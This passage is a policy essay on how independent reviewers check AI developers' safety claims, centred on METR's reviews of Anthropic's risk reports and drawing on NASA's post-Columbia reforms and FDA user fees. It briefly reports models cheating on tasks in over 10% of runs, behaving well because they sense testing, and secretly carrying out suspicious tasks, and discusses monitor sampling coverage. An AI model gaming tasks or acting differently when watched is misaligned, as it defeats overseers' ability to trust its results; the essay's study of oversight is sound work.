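METR had less success in checking the answers independently. It got permission to interview Anthropic employees who hadn't seen the company's replies, but had interviewed only one by the time it published, and it found no substantial inconsistencies. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into its models.

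The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting arguments weak. A model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. METR also had its own results to compare with Anthropic's, having caught Opus 4.6 cheating in more than 10% of runs on one set of long software tasks.

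Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill at secretly carrying out suspicious tasks. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more worried about undiscovered errors in the other experiments.

METR recommended extending the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, from 10% of its use to nearly 100%. The difference is large if misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a model does something suspicious in five sessions, and the monitor detects it in every session it covers. A monitor covering a random 10% of sessions would miss all five 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

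### A survey of 16 employees

The May review was the most critical. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had scored so highly on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer show the limits of its abilities. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

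The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had chosen it, their average estimate could have been 1% or 45%, and 45% would be alarmingly high for a risk described as very low. The question also appeared in a table headed with a line about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five had never directly answered the question.

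METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But following up with only some respondents can bias the result even without pressure. If one person in five misunderstood the question, about two of the 11 who gave the reassuring answer would have too, and nobody went back to ask them.

METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and that METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating an important field of research in the months since its release. In its March review, METR had also drawn some confidence from weeks of public use without a major incident. Evidence from public use is reasonable for judging a model already on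 the market, but it isn't available when a company is deciding whether to release one.

METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer, and dropped that objection from an updated version of the review. It kept its objections to the size and wording of the survey and to the argument as a whole. For example, AI could speed up research dangerously even if people still chose the overall direction, so showing that a model can't do the whole job doesn't rule out the danger. Anthropic would have needed new evidence to answer these objections, not just better wording in the report.

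Exchanging drafts can also let a company bargain with its reviewer. When METR's list of objections shrinks, the company may have fixed its report or persuaded METR to drop some objections. For the October review, METR published only the final version, with a note giving the earlier number of objections. In March and May, it published its original review together with the updated one and advised people to read the original, so anyone could see which objections METR had removed and why.

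Anthropic's right to veto the two 2026 reviews is harder to defend, although METR was always free to say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so people would have noticed if Anthropic had blocked publication. METR disclosed that it had reworded one minor point in March to reveal less about how Anthropic trained its models, and that it had made no redactions in May. In future reviews, it wants companies to have the right to request redactions but not to block publication.

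METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion all three times. The risks may have been low, and METR's own tests support that. But METR has never told Anthropic that a risk was too high, so these cases don't show how Anthropic would respond to a reviewer who did.

### Anthropic's current terms

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires external review only when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions are this heavy. Because the Trust can make this decision, the condition is harder for management to avoid.

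The next report, due by mid-February 2027, may be the first to meet both conditions. But because Anthropic based its November finding on models it expected to have, it could argue that no model in the report has crossed the research threshold yet. That argument would be awkward because the policy's list of planned measures for the threshold also includes external review of Risk Reports and doesn't mention redactions.

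The conflict-of-interest rules are fairly strict about money and personal ties. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them in the organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and the people above them also can't be related to, in a relationship with or living with an Anthropic employee. The rules are looser about future business. Anthropic says it will avoid reviewers likely to write what it wants to hear, and gives the example of a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. An evaluator that earned 90% of its income from AI developers wouldn't fit that example but would still have a lot to lose by upsetting them.

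The Trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and it can also request a review of all or part of a Risk Report. It gained the power to request reviews in April 2026, after all three of the METR reviews described above had begun, so it did not use that power for any of them. It isn't publicly clear whether the Trust asked for METR's later review of the August report's section on automated research. The power may have some effect even if the Trust never uses it, because the people drafting a report know that an outsider could read the full text.

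Once a compulsory or requested review begins, the reviewer has more freedom than METR had in the spring. Anthropic can withhold material only for legal reasons. The reviewer must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish anything, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

The timetable, however, is tight. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, which normally happens after executives have approved it. It then asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days. METR took about seven weeks to review one section of the February report, and the August report was 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic has said since July that it may divide a report among several reviewers, which should help. But even if everyone meets the deadline, the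 comments could arrive five weeks after the decision they concern. Anthropic hopes eventually to finish external reviews before the board and the Trust see a report, and says it may require this later.

### Checking procedure, reasoning and facts

Anthropic's yearly outside check covers only procedure. The reviewer might ask whether the company published its Risk Report on time, collected internal feedback and got the right approvals. The staff survey would probably have passed, because Anthropic ran it, reported it and sent the result to the right people. METR objected to the substance, saying that the answers couldn't support the conclusion.

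Procedural checks are still worth having. They need less expertise, and the company can't easily dispute a missing signature. They also reveal when an organisation has quietly stopped doing something it promised. But a company that knows it will face only procedural checks has a reason to put its effort into paperwork, as some ethics boards seem to do.

Reviewers are unlikely to uncover a false description of the safeguards by checking procedure or reading the argument carefully. Anthropic's bioweapons filters were off for contractors for 11 months. METR's reviews during that time didn't cover biological weapons, but reading the relevant section probably wouldn't have revealed that the filters were off. Someone would have had to log in as a contractor and send a test request, just as the engineers in the Gujarat back-check took their own samples instead of relying on the auditor's notes.

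METR does some of this checking by running its own tests on the models. It has more trouble checking facts about the company, such as how much training pressure was applied to a model or how many sessions a monitor covers. In October 2025 it had to rely on Anthropic's written answers and one interview.

### What the law requires

Laws in California, New York and the European Union all refer to outside assessment of frontier models, but their requirements differ greatly. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow the Californian law closely, takes effect in January 2027. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act.

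| | Duty on large developers | Who picks the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Describe their approach to using outside assessors, and report how far outsiders took part | The developer |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | The developer |
| EU Code of Practice | Have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, with two exceptions | The developer |

A developer could comply with California's reporting rule by truthfully stating that no outsiders took part in its assessment. That might embarrass the developer, particularly if its competitors had all used outside evaluators. An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

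The European code comes closest to requiring outside evaluation, but it has two exceptions. The first covers models that are at least as safe as another model whose risks are already well understood. The second applies when a developer has searched early and still can't find a qualified evaluator, for example after keeping a public call open for 20 working days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because qualified evaluators are so scarce, the second exception could matter a great deal. A developer that offers poor access or little time might find that nobody applies.

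The code is mainly about evaluating models, so an evaluator could meet its requirements without judging the company's overall argument. METR's May review mostly judged the argument instead, testing it against evidence that METR already had. A developer that wanted a thorough check would need both a model evaluation and a review of its argument.

Under all three sets of rules, the developer normally chooses who assesses it. The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model directly or appoint independent experts to do so. This power is the nearest legal equivalent to the Gujarat system of assigned auditors, but the Commission can use it case by case and doesn't have to have every developer assessed each year. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026.

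### Proposals for independent AI auditors

Some people want a profession of AI auditors with much more access than evaluators have today. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, proposed four levels of assurance in January 2026. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that developers already allow, and the highest would be rigorous enough for countries to rely on in a treaty. A scale like this would at least stop a company from calling a week of testing through its public website an "audit".

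SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits. But if developers could choose their certifier, a strict one might lose customers to a lenient one, as can happen with commercial ethics boards.

Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. That would give reviewers a power METR has never had, since Anthropic can read METR's criticism and proceed anyway. It would also make lobbying the reviewers much more worthwhile.

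Most of these plans cover what auditors should see in more detail than who should appoint them, and the Gujarat reform began with the question of appointment. Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI. If only three organisations were qualified, a developer would draw the same one as last year a third of the time, and it would have to trust each new reviewer with its secrets. But much of the benefit in Gujarat may have come from preventing factories from dismissing their auditors, and three organisations are enough to apply the same rule to AI developers. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month. A shared exercise like this makes it harder for one company to drop a critical reviewer unnoticed.

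Paying reviewers for accuracy would be the hardest part to copy, because nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out which reviewer was right. An auditing fund could instead reward accuracy on smaller questions. METR advised Anthropic in 2025 to make more predictions about its models' performance in advance, and reviewers could make such predictions too. A reviewer who forecast next year's test results well might still misjudge a catastrophic risk. But a reviewer whose forecasts were too low year after year would show either poor judgement or a wish to please the developer, and the fund could stop hiring that reviewer without proving which.

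## Whether protected budgets and reporting lines keep reviewers independent

An organisation can shield its own reviewers much as Gujarat shielded its auditors. It can give them money, staff or computing power that the units under review can't withdraw, and let someone outside those units decide the reviewers' pay and promotion. NASA tried this after losing a second space shuttle.

### NASA's safety staff after Columbia

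The shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined NASA's organisation as well as the foam, and found many of the weaknesses that the inquiry into the 1986 loss of Challenger had criticised. That inquiry had described a "silent safety" system that budget cuts had left short of people, independence and authority. The Board had expected to find a vigorous safety operation because of that earlier criticism.

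Safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding, and the programme's managers had to keep to a budget and a launch schedule. Managers could weaken the staff's objections without threatening anyone, by paying for less safety analysis. The safety staff then had less evidence to bring to meetings, where they faced engineers who knew far more about the problem.

The programme also decided which faults were serious. In October 2002, three months before Columbia took off, a large piece of foam hit a booster on another shuttle. Managers chose not to classify this as an in-flight anomaly, a label that would have put more pressure on them to deal with it before flying again.

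The board recommended moving these decisions from the programme to a technical authority. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. According to the text published by Spaceflight Now, the authority would set technical standards, be the only body able to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready for launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

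NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who appointed specialists called warrant holders to approve standards and waivers in their fields. It also created an Engineering and Safety Center, which, according to NASA (2004), was providing independent testing and analysis across the agency. This addressed safety staff's need for their own evidence, which secure salaries alone do not meet.

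Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in April 2005, replaced the warrant holders within about a year. He wanted technical authority to belong to the engineering departments at NASA's field centres, under the centre directors, because a separate hierarchy made it less clear who was responsible for the engineering. NASA kept the rule that programmes shouldn't fund the people who exercised this authority, and let disputes go up to headquarters. The new arrangement put the authority closer to people who knew the hardware. But the centres relied on the big programmes for much of their work, so a centre director had some reason to please the managers of those programmes.

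In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the next shuttle because foam might still come off the tank. Griffin, the administrator, overruled them, and the flight went well. The two officials hadn't tried to stop him, since the crew could have sheltered on the space station if the shuttle had been damaged. They were evidently independent enough to object on the record, which the safety staff had not done during Columbia's last flight. But the decision remained with the administrator, who was also responsible for finishing the space station.

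The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without another fatal accident. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row is about two in three. NASA had also redesigned parts of the tank and begun inspecting each shuttle in orbit.

### Drug reviewers who work to a deadline

Reviewers with secure funding can still come under pressure from the conditions attached to it. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of the FDA's reviews of new drugs. The fees covered 7% of that cost in 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). By the 2025 financial year they covered 77%, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*.

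The FDA's fee system keeps individual companies from using their fees as leverage. The agency pools the money, and about 80% of it is meant to come from yearly charges on drugs already approved. The rest comes from fees that companies pay when they apply, so the agency keeps the application fee even if it rejects the drug.

But in return, the industry as a whole gets to negotiate goals with the FDA every five years, mainly for how quickly the agency will make decisions, and Congress has generally accepted the result unchanged. The current law expires in September 2027. The two sides have already negotiated the next agreement, and an FDA official expects Congress to renew the programme, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

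The FDA promises to decide on 90% of applications within six months for priority drugs and, since 1997, within ten months for most others. It can meet the deadline by refusing a drug, so the deadline doesn't force it to approve any. Patients have benefited from the faster reviews. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

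Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, explain why the deadline might still affect the quality of decisions. If the FDA misses its goals, the failure is immediately visible and the agency could lose tens of millions of dollars that pay for staff, while the harm from approving a dangerous drug may take years to appear. The FDA also has less reason to hurry once a review is late, because that review can no longer count towards the goal.

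The timing of approvals fits this account. Among priority drugs still under review, the approval rate in the sixth month was about eight times the rate in the fourth. By the eighth month, it had dropped to roughly a twelfth of its sixth-month level. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed.

### The dispute over drug safety

It is much less certain whether the rush led to worse decisions. In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline, compared with 3% of other drugs, later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the FDA's most severe label.

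The FDA couldn't reproduce the numbers. A senior official, Douglas Throckmorton, also said that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, approval near a deadline was normal and hardly a sign of unusual haste.

Carpenter published a correction that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. He admitted missing four or five black-box warnings, but said that many warnings were missing from the FDA's records too. Only 28% of the drugs in his revised data were approved near a deadline, so he and Throckmorton probably classified approvals differently.

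The percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. With so few cases, correcting for four or five missing warnings reduced the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold.

The 2012 paper by Carpenter and colleagues used a longer sample and controlled for the disease each drug treated, its novelty and the company's experience. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and almost seven times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this data set also contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding factors. After correcting for both, they found a link that was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so his agency's reputation was at stake in the dispute, as was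 Carpenter's.

Part of the pattern could arise because reviewers are likely to use all the time they have on drugs they doubt, and those drugs may also be more likely to cause trouble later. It is fairly clear that the deadlines changed the timing of FDA approvals, but not that they made the approvals less safe. According to Carpenter and colleagues, the FDA began to follow the deadlines less strictly in the spring of 2008.

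### A legal floor well below the actual budget

Congress meant the fees to add to the FDA's tax funding, not replace it, so the agency can use them only if tax funding stays above a floor, set at the 1997 level adjusted for inflation. In 2025, the FDA's general funding was $3.52 billion and the floor was $1.59 billion, so Congress could have cut that funding by more than half and the agency could still have used the fees. A separate floor for tax money spent on drug review would have allowed a 28% cut in that spending.

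The floors also protect funding but not staff. In 2025, the government eliminated about 3,500 FDA posts, nearly 20% of the workforce (ITIF, *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation*, 2025). The FDA still recorded slightly more staff time on drug review that year than the year before, but it counts approved leave as time worked, so some departures may not show up in the total. The agency also spent less than it collected in fees that year, and its reserve grew from $297 million to $414 million.

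### What AI developers promise their safety staff

A safety team at an AI developer would face a problem like the FDA's if its computing power depended on finishing tests before a launch. So far, developers' formal promises on resources have been too general to create that problem or to offer much protection.

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to giving the people who manage systemic risks appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. The company's management bodies must oversee the allocation. Listing more than staff is useful because a team can have plenty of people and still be unable to run its tests. But the code doesn't quantify "appropriate", and the developer is the first to judge what it means.

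At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources", but the policy doesn't define "sufficient", give the officer a budget or set out what happens if executives refuse a request. The FDA's arrangement, for all its faults, is much more specific:

| | Who sets the amount? | Who can cut it? | Who would know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug review | Congress, using a formula and goals the FDA negotiates with industry | Congress; the government can also cut staff | Anyone who reads the yearly accounts |
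| EU code | The developer | The developer, with its board overseeing | The board, and the Commission if it asks |
| Anthropic's officer | Anthropic's management | Anthropic's management | The officer and affected staff, and the board if someone tells it |

The officer's independence depends as much on their job security and pay as on the budget. Anthropic's policy doesn't cover who can dismiss the officer or set their pay. Under European banking law, a bank can't remove its head of risk without prior approval from the board members who supervise management. A similar rule at an AI developer wouldn't stop executives from making the job unpleasant, but they would have to explain a dismissal to board members, who might ask whether it was a response to something the officer had recently refused to approve.

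### Reporting a shortage

Staff who notice that a safety team is short of resources can report it. Anthropic lets employees report possible breaches of its policy anonymously or by name. They can choose between at least two recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate, protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it couldn't substantiate. It must tell the board promptly if it confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk.

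California's SB 53 makes some of this a legal requirement. Large developers must give certain staff who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who makes a report, and share the reports with directors at least quarterly.

These channels work best for clear breaches, such as a missing approval or a disabled filter. A shortage of resources is harder to report because the employee has to show that what the team received wasn't "sufficient". Suppose a team asks for 2,000 chips and gets 500. If the policy promised 1,000, any member of the team could report a breach. Under the current wording, the officer could reply that 500 was enough, and an investigator would have no standard to judge by. Stating a number doesn't guarantee that the team will get the resources, since OpenAI did so in its computing pledge and didn't meet it, but it gives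 staff a specific shortfall to report.

### Shares, posts and appeals

A developer could try to protect its reviewers by promising them a fixed share of its resources. Such a promise is simple to check, and the amount grows with the company. Anthropic's original policy included a small promise of this kind, to use 1% of compute for elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. In October 2024, the company replaced this with a requirement to match the effort it would expect from attackers because, it said, specific methods become outdated. The new rule fits the purpose of the testing more closely, but outsiders would find it much harder to check whether the company had followed it.

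The main objection to fixed shares is that they encourage low-value work. Suppose reviewers get 5% of a company's 100,000 chips and have good uses for all 5,000. A year later, the company has 300,000 chips and the reviewers get 15,000, but they have good uses for only 8,000. They will probably find something to do with the other 7,000, because giving them back might look like admitting that the share is too high. The company might have reduced risk more by using those chips to monitor customers' use of its models.

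The FDA's fee law partly addresses this by letting the agency keep unspent fees for later years, so it doesn't have to waste money to avoid losing it. If the reserve exceeds 14 weeks of spending, the next year's fees go down, and if it falls below 10 weeks, they go up. Reviewers at an AI developer could similarly lend out chips they didn't need and build up credit for later. Getting the chips back would be difficult in the middle of somebody else's training run, so the reviewers would need a firm right to reclaim them.

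A minimum headcount is harder to reinterpret than a minimum share of chips, because people are easy to count. The FDA's current fee law pays for 352 new posts over five years and sets the funding for each year's hires. But funded posts can stay empty. By September 2025, the FDA's main drug centre had filled only one of four reviewer posts it had planned under a separate adjustment for workload. A company could also meet a headcount by replacing experienced researchers with new graduates, or by hiring people and giving them too little computing power. And if AI systems take over more of the testing, headcount will become a worse measure each year of how much testing gets done.

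A right of appeal to the board doesn't fix the size of the reviewers' budget, so it can't lock in a bad amount. Reviewers would ask for what they needed and appeal any refusal to people who don't run the products. Banks whose chief risk officers reported directly to the board had better results, which gives this approach some tentative support. But it only works if someone appeals. A safety lead who goes to the board after the chief executive refuses a request for 500 chips may get them and then find every later request harder.

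The company could avoid this by showing the board every quarter what reviewers asked for and what they received, whether or not anyone complained. Reviewers might then inflate their requests to make the gap look worse. The board would learn more from a list of the tests that reviewers dropped for lack of staff, chips or time, because an outside expert could judge whether each one would have been worth running.
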